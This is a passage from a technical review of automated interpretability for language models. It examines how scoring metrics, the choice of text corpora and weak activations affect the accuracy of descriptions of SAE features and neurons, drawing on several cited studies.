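| F1 | 0.67 | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.995 | 0.71 |

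Precision does not fall when a description misses a mode, however large the mode is. The other metrics fall sharply when the description misses half of the firings, but hardly at all when it misses 1%. In the 1% case, F1 would drop by 0.005, which exceeds Oikarinen and colleagues' threshold of 0.001, so F1 passes by their standard. But the drop is detectable only with complete labels and a judge that makes no mistakes.

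The last two columns show a further problem. F1 and correlation, two of the metrics that pass both tests, score the third description much lower than the second, even though only the third mentions the component's second mode, if only roughly. The lower score is reasonable if the aim is to predict when the component fires, because "knitting patterns" is wrong 99 times out of 100. But for someone who wants to find every component that responds to knitting, only the third description is useful. "Chess notation or sock patterns" would serve both purposes, but an explainer cannot infer from a single sock pattern that the component responds to socks specifically.

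Metrics that only count firings also ignore their strength. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features, each with a rule that one kind of scene activates it strongly, another moderately and a third not at all. They then compared the correct description with one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scores were strictly higher for the correct description on at most 22 of the 80 features, while Zhang and Wang's own score, which accounts for strength, was higher on all 80. They designed the comparison to isolate this difference, so it does not show how often descriptions get the strengths wrong. But it does mean that "sock patterns, and sometimes chess notation" could score as well on metrics that ignore strength as "chess notation, and sometimes sock patterns."

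### Do harder counterexamples help?

Random non-activating passages make an easy test. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, as Paulo and colleagues note, so a random passage will rarely contain even the word a feature fires on. The judge is therefore rarely tested on whether the feature fires on that word everywhere or only in certain contexts.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test descriptions against negative sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. McCann describes their work as correcting a recall bias in detection scoring, meaning that the usual test rewards descriptions for covering the activating passages but hardly penalizes them for covering too much else. Ma and colleagues report that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and do not account for polysemanticity, and that the harder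 negatives expose biases in existing methods.

For the chess component, a close negative might be a newspaper report of a tournament that contains no moves. The description "chess" would fail on it and "chess notation" would pass. However, neither result says anything about socks. A negative is by definition a passage on which the component does not fire, and a missing mode consists of passages on which it does. Harder negatives can therefore show that a description is too broad, but not that it leaves something out. (They do not reveal collision either, unless they happen to be passages that activate a similar feature.)

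Ma and colleagues' other proposal is more relevant to a missing mode. They replace the single phrase with a structured description in several parts and refine it repeatedly with a tree-based method. They found both changes improved the descriptions. A description in parts can at least include the sock patterns, if some appear among the examples. *SAGE* (2025) makes a similar criticism of descriptions written in a single pass.

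In another kind of test, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and researchers check whether the component fires on them. He et al. used this test on a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions, and none of the texts activated it. Their own explainer identified the Dart programming language instead, and texts written from that description activated the feature strongly. Neuronpedia describes another feature as third-person singular verbs, but it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

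The chess component would pass this test perfectly, because every text with chess notation activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests on generated texts generally favor descriptions that are too narrow. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) runs a related test of whether features fire on new texts similar to their top examples, and finds that the features of larger SAEs do so less reliably. This test also covers only the mode that researchers already know about.

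To find a missing mode, researchers have to look for texts that activate the component but don't fit its description. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for features that seemed to represent reasoning. Adding a few cue words to texts without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features, depending on the setting. For the others, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the features, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the features stopped firing. This is a much more demanding test than detection. But the cue words gave the researchers an idea of what to try, whereas the description "chess notation" would give them no reason to try texts that mention socks.

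### Why do untrained networks get similar scores?

A high score does not even show that the model learned the function in question. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in three untrained variants:

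- all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the model as it was before training began.

As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the descriptions and judged them, mainly by fuzzing.

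In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained variants overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and untrained variants was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random single-layer models.

Heap and colleagues' data suggest an explanation. A network with random weights still transmits information about which token it received, and SAEs trained on it tend to find features that fire on one token or a few. Such features are easy to describe, and their activations are easy to predict. In the trained models, each feature's activation was spread over more tokens, and over more still in later layers, but the score did not reflect this. A component that responds to something more abstract can therefore get the same score as one that fires on the word "castling".

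The scores still carry some information. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection accuracy of 0.74 for a trained SAE, against 0.54 for an untrained SAE applied to a trained model. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for one type of SAE, random baselines remained competitive with full training on four evaluation metrics. Heap and colleagues call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies", and do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

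### Can the scores still rank descriptions?

Researchers who use these scores can reply that they don't need proof that a description is complete. Paulo and colleagues use scores to filter out bad descriptions, tune their pipeline and detect poor SAEs, and a rough ranking is enough for all three.

There is decent evidence that the scores track how good a description is. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fit 700 passages. The scores' rank correlations with these ratings were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how consistently each metric scores correct descriptions above wrong ones, using neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1, the correlation metric reached 0.88, but it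 fell to 0.66 when computed on a mix of top-activating and random inputs.

Existing descriptions are also informative in new settings. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) sorted features into agency, event and world categories based on their activations. Classifiers given only the features' Neuronpedia descriptions, which came from different datasets, predicted these categories better than chance.

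But these results mostly concern large differences, such as whether a description is right or wrong. The human raters saw an average of about nine passages per description, so they were even less likely than a judge model to see a rare function. The scores also don't always agree with each other. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44, and one description scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Scores this rough are good enough to choose "food" over "tokens near prepositions", but they can't reliably rank a complete description of the chess component above one that leaves out the socks.

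## Does the description change when the texts change?

The chess component's rare mode was present in the corpus, so a large enough sample would eventually have included it. But if all the text comes from a source that lacks the mode, adding more does not help. A million passages from chess magazines would contain no sock patterns, so the description "chess notation" would score perfectly on all of them.

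### One neuron on three datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave the first clear demonstration that a description can depend on the corpus. In their setup, BERT, a language model from 2018, represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They call each number a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the vector and not a unit of a multilayer perceptron. They looked at the sentences that gave a neuron its highest values.

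Neuron 221's top-activating examples followed a different pattern in each of three collections of text. The top examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests the description "song titles". The top examples from Wikipedia opened with a date, including one about Everton football club's plans for a new stadium and another about an RAF pilot in the Battle of Britain. In a collection of novels, the top examples described someone taking out an object: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat.

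The researchers used four datasets to find out whether neuron 221 was unusual: Quora questions (164,246 sentences), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and sentences from online novels (198,085). Each set of ten sentences came from one dataset and went to two annotators, who noted any property that several of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. A set contained either the top examples for a randomly chosen neuron, the top examples for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 numbers), or sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples.

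| What the ten sentences were | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences that fit a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns often changed completely from one dataset to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across all four. This average probably comes from few neurons. The paper reports 25 neurons, but its counts for each dataset, between five and eight, add up to 25, so that number seems to refer to sets of sentences rather than distinct neurons. The paper gives no confidence interval for the average.

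A random direction should have no special role in the model, yet the top examples for random directions shared a pattern as often as those for neurons did. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a component represents anything in particular.

### Why do the top examples mislead?

Latitude offers a comparison. The northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking, while those in Chile are in or near a desert. Someone who had to work out what latitude measures from a list of the ten northernmost Italian towns would probably answer "German-speaking". The towns on the list do have this in common, but only because neighboring towns tend to be alike.

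Bolukbasi and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. Within each region, BERT places sentences with similar content close together, a pattern the researchers call local semantic coherence. The sentences farthest along any direction in a dataset therefore tend to be close together and share a topic.

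To test this, they compared the similarities among a direction's top examples with the similarities between each top example and its nearest neighbors in the whole space. The two distributions overlapped by 0.026 on average when annotators had found a pattern and by 0.010 when they had not. The difference is statistically significant, but 0.026 is a small overlap on a scale that goes up to 1. This test alone does not seem enough to support the conclusion that the patterns come primarily from local geometry.

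Some directions track a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept global if it becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, just as June days get longer toward the north almost everywhere. They call it dataset-level if it follows the direction only within one region, just as it gets colder toward the north in Italy but warmer in Chile.

They looked for both kinds with 915 tokens common in all four datasets. For each neuron, they divided a dataset's sentences into five bands of activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. The single-dataset rates would give about 0.5% if the datasets were independent, so some global directions probably exist. However,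 the tokens that most often behaved this way include "can", "is" and "that", which an explainer would be unlikely to mention.

Unusual sentences also distort the lists of top examples. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The three sentences that appeared most often all contain nested quotation marks, as do the song questions that activated neuron 221. The description "song titles" may therefore reflect the oddities of Quora more than the neuron. However, the patterns still changed with the texts when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

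They also blame the annotators for some of the patterns. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set of sentences and another only 0.56, so some patterns were probably imaginary.

### Do the descriptions of SAE features change too?

The BERT study used one number per sentence, mostly from the final layer, and examined layers 2 and 7 only informally. Current methods usually describe SAE features token by token, where the same problem may not arise.

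In the closest test, van der Ben and colleagues described and scored the same SAE features on four corpora: the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and code from GitHub.

The intraclass correlation measures how stable the scores are. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between features that persist across corpora. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the corpus changes, and about 0 if a feature's score on one corpus doesn't help predict its score on another. For detection scores, it was 0.15 in the small model Pythia-160M and 0.41 in Apertus-8B. For simulation scores, it was lower, at 0.03 and 0.16 respectively.

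Detection scores were about as unstable with new random examples from the *same* corpus (0.18 and 0.07), so much of the apparent effect of the corpus could be sampling noise. This would also help to explain why the features with the best simulation scores differed between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. The two top tens shared even fewer features than chance would predict.

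The wording of the descriptions changed less than the scores did, at least as measured by an embedding model. But this measure might miss differences that matter. For example, it could rate a description about pathogens as similar to one about computer viruses, although a researcher searching for biological hazards would want only the first.

### How much does a feature depend on the surrounding words?

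A corpus also determines the contexts in which each word appears. The features in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* come from Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs. For a feature in this collection, Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from SlimPajama, a corpus for pretraining, which is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Passages like these will almost never contain "coffee" by itself, so they cannot show whether a feature would activate on the word alone.

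The coffee study tested this directly on three features, with single words and short phrases:

- The feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", the one that fires on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone, responds mainly to tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank". The researchers consider it too dependent on context to be interpretable under its current description.
- The feature for "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" depends on context in a more predictable way. It fires weakly on "coffee" and "caffeine" by themselves and more strongly when there is a reference to coffee nearby. It responds to "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".
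- The feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" hardly depends on context at all. It fires on "coffee" even after a string of nonsense words.

Nobody could predict these differences from the descriptions. The second feature's description comes closest, because "topics related to" suggests that the feature may respond to words other than "coffee". The test is small, with hand-picked features and only a few words of context, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

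The same study found a feature whose description is too narrow. The feature is described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also fires on "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. When the researchers steered the feature strongly downward, the model avoided the word in a text about photography too. The description probably missed this use because the explainer was given few or no examples about photography. A description such as "the word 'exposure'" would have been shorter and more accurate.

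Other components respond to the surrounding text more than to any particular word. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found many of them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six attention heads in that layer spread their attention widely and are not very sensitive to content, so together they compute something close to a weighted average of the preceding text. Their contribution to a neuron j is then approximately

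Σ pᵢ · cⱼ(xᵢ), summed over the tokens xᵢ so far,

where pᵢ is a weight that depends on a token's position and cⱼ(xᵢ) is a fixed amount for each token in the vocabulary. To see what kind of text activates the neuron, a researcher can list the tokens with the highest and lowest cⱼ.

For neuron 704, the highest-ranked words include "favour", "centre", "London" and "BBC", and the lowest-ranked include "favor", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson describes the neuron as separating Commonwealth from American English. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious text or code. On 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contribution.

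A standard description of a neuron that responds to British text could easily be wrong. The neuron may fire on "the" in the middle of a British newspaper article, where the evidence is spread over hundreds of earlier tokens. If the explainer is given a 32-token passage with "the" marked, the passage may contain no sign that the text is British. A corpus of only American text would not reveal the neuron's role at all.

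Gibson's method largely avoids this problem because it calculates each token's effect from the model's weights. It needs only one ordinary text to set the scale, and neuron 704 did not fire on that text. Gibson argues that this makes the results less vulnerable to the illusion in BERT, which seems right. However, the method covers only the first layer, and only the part of a neuron's input that comes from these six heads. The researcher must also choose the words of the description. The lists for neuron 704 include places and institutions as well as spellings, so "texts from or about Britain and Australia" would fit them nearly as well.

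### From web text to chat

People mostly use language models through chat, but researchers often train SAEs on pretraining text. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used pretraining documents to train an SAE on GPT-4o's base model (the version that has had only pretraining), then applied the SAE to chat conversations. The choice of corpus affects both which features the SAE learns and which examples the explainer receives.

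Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the first of these effects in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one with text from the Pile and the other with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers then looked for features related to how the model refuses harmful requests.

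The most relevant features of the chat SAE fired at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal. The Pile SAE had no feature this specific. Its closest match often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent harm in general. Another high-ranking Pile SAE feature fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to learn a feature for them. If so, no description of the Pile SAE's features could have clearly identified the refusal mechanism.

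The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text captured the chat model's refusals better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The experiment covers one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of model and text, which is a limitation because SAEs can differ even when their training text is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights, and in one case the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

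There is also evidence that SAEs transfer fairly well. In an earlier post, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Kissane's group found that base-model SAEs worked about as well as chat-model SAEs in the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, but not in Gemma v1 2B. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested six larger or newer models and found that applying a base-model SAE to a chat model and chat text increased the unexplained part of the internal states by only 7% to 8%.

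An SAE can reconstruct a chat model's states well even when its features activate on different tokens than they do in the base model. Galichin and colleagues gave the base and chat versions of each model identical text and selected the tokens on which their internal states clearly differed, roughly 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in each version, and the two lists shared only five. A description that is accurate for the base model can therefore be out of date for the chat model that people use.

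Even within a single model, features can also fail to transfer from one dataset to another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 features for distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones transferred inconsistently to other datasets about the same distinction.

One remedy is to use several corpora together. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using both chat conversations and web text, to reveal a wider range of behavior.

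If researchers pool datasets and then take the strongest activations overall, as Choi and colleagues did, the top examples may all come from one dataset. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from two datasets overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one dataset had higher activations than all ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would have included only the first. Taking the top examples from each dataset separately would avoid this with little extra work.

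### Which texts has nobody tried?

Even a mixture of chat and web text covers only familiar kinds of input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point in reply to two studies from the company Goodfire, which conclude that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. The post argues that one reason to study a model's components is to predict problematic behavior before anyone has seen it, and that such behavior is likely to appear in unusual situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence of success, and how interpretable a model looks depends largely on the choice of prompts and documents. The post suggests testing whether a description predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

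It lists five kinds of text on which it would like to see the methods tested:

- In-context learning, where the model has to pick up a new pattern from the prompt itself. The post suggests generating a random simulated environment, giving the model a series of observations from it, and asking for the next one.
- Gibberish, meaning random words or phrases strung together.
- Glitch tokens such as "solidgoldmagikarp", and other sequences that make models behave strangely.
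- System prompts, constitutions and other documents that developers give special emphasis in the later stages of training.
- Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and other malicious prompts.

The post asks which texts Goodfire used but offers no evidence that neurons are harder to describe on the five kinds of text it lists. The differences between web text and chat make the concern plausible, especially for malicious prompts, since Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE had no specific feature for harmful requests. One coffee feature still fired on "coffee" when the words before it were nonsense, which is a little evidence against the concern for gibberish.

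## Do weak activations carry meaning, or are they noise?

Even on familiar text, a description usually fits a component's strong activations better than its weak ones. Leaving out the weak activations loses nothing if they are noise. But if the model uses them, the description misses part of what the component does, perhaps a large part, because components tend to fire weakly much more often than strongly.

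We should expect some noise from superposition, because overlapping directions interfere with one another. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04 (1/√512). A direction present with a strength of 10 therefore changes an unrelated component's activation by about ±0.4.

But a weak activation can also reflect partial evidence, as when the coffee feature fires only weakly on "coffee" by itself. It can also belong to a second mode that never activates the component strongly. The size of an activation is not enough to determine which of these explanations is right.

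### How much does a model lose without its weak activations?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues examined how the meaning of an SAE feature depends on how strongly it activates. One of their features responds to Arabic script. At high activations nearly all the text was Arabic. Low activations included more non-Arabic text, but most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text. The researchers argued that strong activations are the most important to interpret correctly because they affect the model's predictions more.

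Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak activations matter by removing them. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with a mixture-of-experts design. Most neurons in such a model belong to groups called experts, and a small part of the network, the router, selects a few experts for each token. One shared expert also runs on every token.

A follow-up by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, describes the procedure, which the researchers applied to every token in every layer:

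1. Take the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose.
2. Rank them by the strength of their activations on this token.
3. Keep the strongest 320 and set the other 3,776 (92.2%) to zero.
4. Leave the shared expert unchanged.

The ablation raised the model's average loss by only 2.9%. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They think strong activations are both more important to the model and easier to describe precisely.

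The ablation is good evidence that weak activations contribute little to this model's ordinary performance. It removed thousands of them at once, so it is also unlikely that their tiny individual effects add up to a large one.

The ablation is weaker evidence about what descriptions can safely omit, partly because it compares a neuron with other neurons on the same token, whereas a list of top-activating examples compares a neuron with itself on other tokens. The ablation can remove a neuron at its maximum activation of 2 because it isn't among the 320 strongest on that token. It can also keep a neuron at 5 that sometimes reaches 50, even though no explainer would be shown that example.

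"Strong" also covers far more activations here than in a typical explainer's prompt. Activations above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd make up 6% of the total. If a neuron's expert receives 300,000 tokens from a corpus, that is 18,000 activations, while the explainer in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline receives 40 passages. So even if the other 94% are worthless, a description based on the few strongest examples could miss most of the activations that matter.

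The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons researchers count. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. (This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. By either count, the model can do without most of its activations on any one token, judged by average loss.

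### Can a small activation have an important function?

The neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, like those in many current models, are of a type called SwiGLU. Each neuron computes two numbers from the model's internal state, the gate g and the up value u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

For large positive gates, SiLU(g) is close to g. For negative gates, it is negative but never lower than about −0.28. A neuron with a negative gate therefore has an activation at most about 0.28 times the size of its up value. If the gate and the up value are both negative, the activation is positive but usually small.

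A researcher who looks only at the final activation cannot tell this case from an ordinary weak positive one. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for examining such neurons, separates all four combinations of signs because they sometimes have quite different functions. An ablation that keeps only the strongest activations will remove most of those with a negative gate, whatever their function.

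Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations". The phrase implies that the ablation damaged the model's reasoning, and that putting back the activations with two negative numbers repaired at least some of the damage. If so, the model lost more of its reasoning ability than the 2.9% average suggests, and that ability depended on some of the activations that looked dispensable.

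*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) gives more direct evidence that weak activations can carry meaning. A pre-activation is the sum a neuron computes before applying its activation function. Unlike ReLU, smoother functions let small negative values through, and these would look like noise in a list of activations sorted by strength. Some neurons use this negative range to separate similar inputs, often ones involving determiners and prepositions ("the", "of"), especially in the early layers. When the researchers zeroed only the negative pre-activations of a small group of these neurons, the model got worse overall and its grammar suffered. Control interventions, including ones matched for their effect on the model's loss, did not disrupt grammar in the same way.

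The results also depend on which number researchers use to rank neurons. *SGA-Sparse* (2026), a study of how to make models run faster by skipping neurons, compared ranking by the gate with ranking by the up value, without retraining the models. When 85% of the neurons in LLaMA-3.2-3B were skipped, average accuracy on a set of tasks was 9.8 percentage points higher with the up value. Ranking by the gate alone discards neurons with a small gate and a large up value, whose product may not be small. A researcher who used the gate to decide which activations are weak would therefore overestimate how much weak activations matter, because much of the damage would come from discarding activations that were not weak.

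### What do components respond to when they fire weakly?

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from different parts of its activation range. They set neurons in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to zero one at a time. For each of 50,000 photographs, they recorded how the network's loss and accuracy changed and combined the two changes into one measure of the neuron's impact on that photograph. They then sorted the photographs by the neuron's activation and added up the impacts, ignoring their signs.

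| Photographs included, strongest activations first | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of impact, average over all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

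The weaker half of the activations accounts for over a fifth of the total impact. A photograph among the 15 with the strongest activations has more than eight times the impact of an average one, but there are so few of these photographs that together they account for a tiny part of the total. MILAN, an earlier method that Oikarinen and Weng discuss, bases its descriptions on these 15 photographs.

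These results look very different from those of Tigges and colleagues, partly because the two groups add up effects differently. Suppose that removing a neuron's weak activations raises the loss by 0.01 on half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.01 on the other half. The average loss does not change, so by that measure the weak activations are useless. Oikarinen and Weng's measure ignores signs, so it counts each change as impact. It shows that weak activations affect the output, but not that they improve it. Average loss can miss real benefits on some inputs because harm on others cancels them out. The networks also differ in kind, so both results may be correct.

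The content of the weakly activating photographs is better evidence of meaning than the totals are. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the top photographs would call it a snow neuron. Random interference would be unlikely to pick out one kind of animal so consistently. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, with different types of bird at different strengths, so "birds" would be a reasonable description.

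Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. For the snow neuron, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the probability that the photograph contains that concept. They choose the concepts and weights to predict the neuron's activation on all the photographs in a training set, so the description can also include concepts that activate the neuron more weakly, with smaller weights.

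Another approach is to divide the activation range and describe each part separately. In *Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco cluster a neuron's activations by strength and look for a logical combination of concepts, such as "A or B but not C", that fits each cluster.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, applied a similar idea to language models. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on five collections of texts labeled by topic, sentiment or emotion. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the model's internal state, as in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. For each neuron and each label, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's values on texts with that label. They then assigned the label the range from μ − τσ to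 μ + τσ, where τ sets the width of the range.

The method works only if the ranges for different labels do not overlap too much. In each case the values were roughly normally distributed. If two such distributions have equal standard deviations and means two standard deviations apart, a range with τ = 1 around the first mean captures 68% of the first label's values and 16% of the second's. If the means are the same, it captures 68% of both, so the range cannot help distinguish the labels. Haider and colleagues found limited overlap for the neurons with the highest activations and much more for the others. In GPT-2, the distributions overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

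To test whether the ranges mattered to the model, they tried to remove one label's concept while leaving the rest intact. They set the neurons most active for that label to zero, either on every text or only when their values fell within the label's range. Zeroing only within the range reduced the unwanted effect on other labels by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in Llama. Changing fewer values would be expected to reduce this effect somewhat, but a large reduction is hard to explain if a value's position within the range carries no information.

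Their examples suggest a gradual change of subject more than a set of separate roles. On news stories about microprocessors, neuron 1525 in Llama has values near the middle of its science and technology range. Near the top of that range, the stories are also about business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Near the bottom, they include one about a genetic change that turns animals into marathon runners. All of these are science and technology stories because the researchers drew them from that category. A low value here is also not necessarily close to zero, so it is not weak in quite the same sense as a weak SAE feature activation.

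Cammarata reports that neurons in current language models also respond to a wider range of subjects when they fire weakly. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on stories about other voyages, and on steam engines and other technology of the period. He finds that including weak activations mostly adds related subjects, and seldom makes an understandable neuron incomprehensible. His evidence is informal, though, and he notes that his count of neurons with one main function depends partly on which activations he treats as weak.

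The method of separating strong activations from weak ones can change which tokens a researcher studies. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens, once with an activation of 20 and otherwise below 5. A researcher who studies the top 5% of activations will look at 50 tokens, while one who studies activations above half the maximum will look at one. Cammarata is wary of applying any one standard to all neurons, because he thinks a neuron's own pattern of activation is informative.

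This kind of widening makes a description less inaccurate than a separate mode does. If a passage about a steam engine makes the *Titanic* slightly more likely to appear, a weak activation of the *Titanic* neuron may mean "a little evidence for the *Titanic*", and the short description would then be correct at every strength. The snow neuron is harder to explain this way. Sled dogs might connect its two roles, but a photograph of a dog is not usually weak evidence of skiing. So a researcher has to look at the weakly activating examples to find out whether a description applies to them.

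### Do larger models depend on fewer activations?

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. To find out how far those figures generalize, inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense models, which run all their neurons on every token. The researchers measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

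In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons (roughly 1.3 million, compared with 37,000), so it needed about 20 times as many. The other families showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

| Family of models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
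|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the view that most weak activations are dispensable, increasingly so in larger models. The rising number matters more for explaining a particular prediction, because nobody can examine 286,000 neurons for one token. A researcher would have to rely on their descriptions, including for neurons firing well below their maximum.

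Part of the increase may come from the test's limit, which is set as a percentage of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise. A model with a loss of 3 nats is allowed a rise of 0.087 nats, while one with a loss of 2 nats is allowed only 0.058. Larger models would probably need fewer neurons if the limit were the same number of nats for every model.

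The follow-up also casts doubt on how selective expert neurons are. In two mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router had sent to its expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in these models therefore comes from how tokens are sorted before the neurons process them. This may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it there.

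### What can a small change in average loss hide?

All of these sparsity results rest on average loss, which is a poor way to detect rare functions. Suppose that some of a model's weak activations support a function that matters on one token in 100,000, and that removing it costs 5 nats there. This is a severe failure. The probability of the correct token falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, for example from 90% to 0.6%. But the average loss rises by only

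5 / 100,000 = 0.00005 nats.

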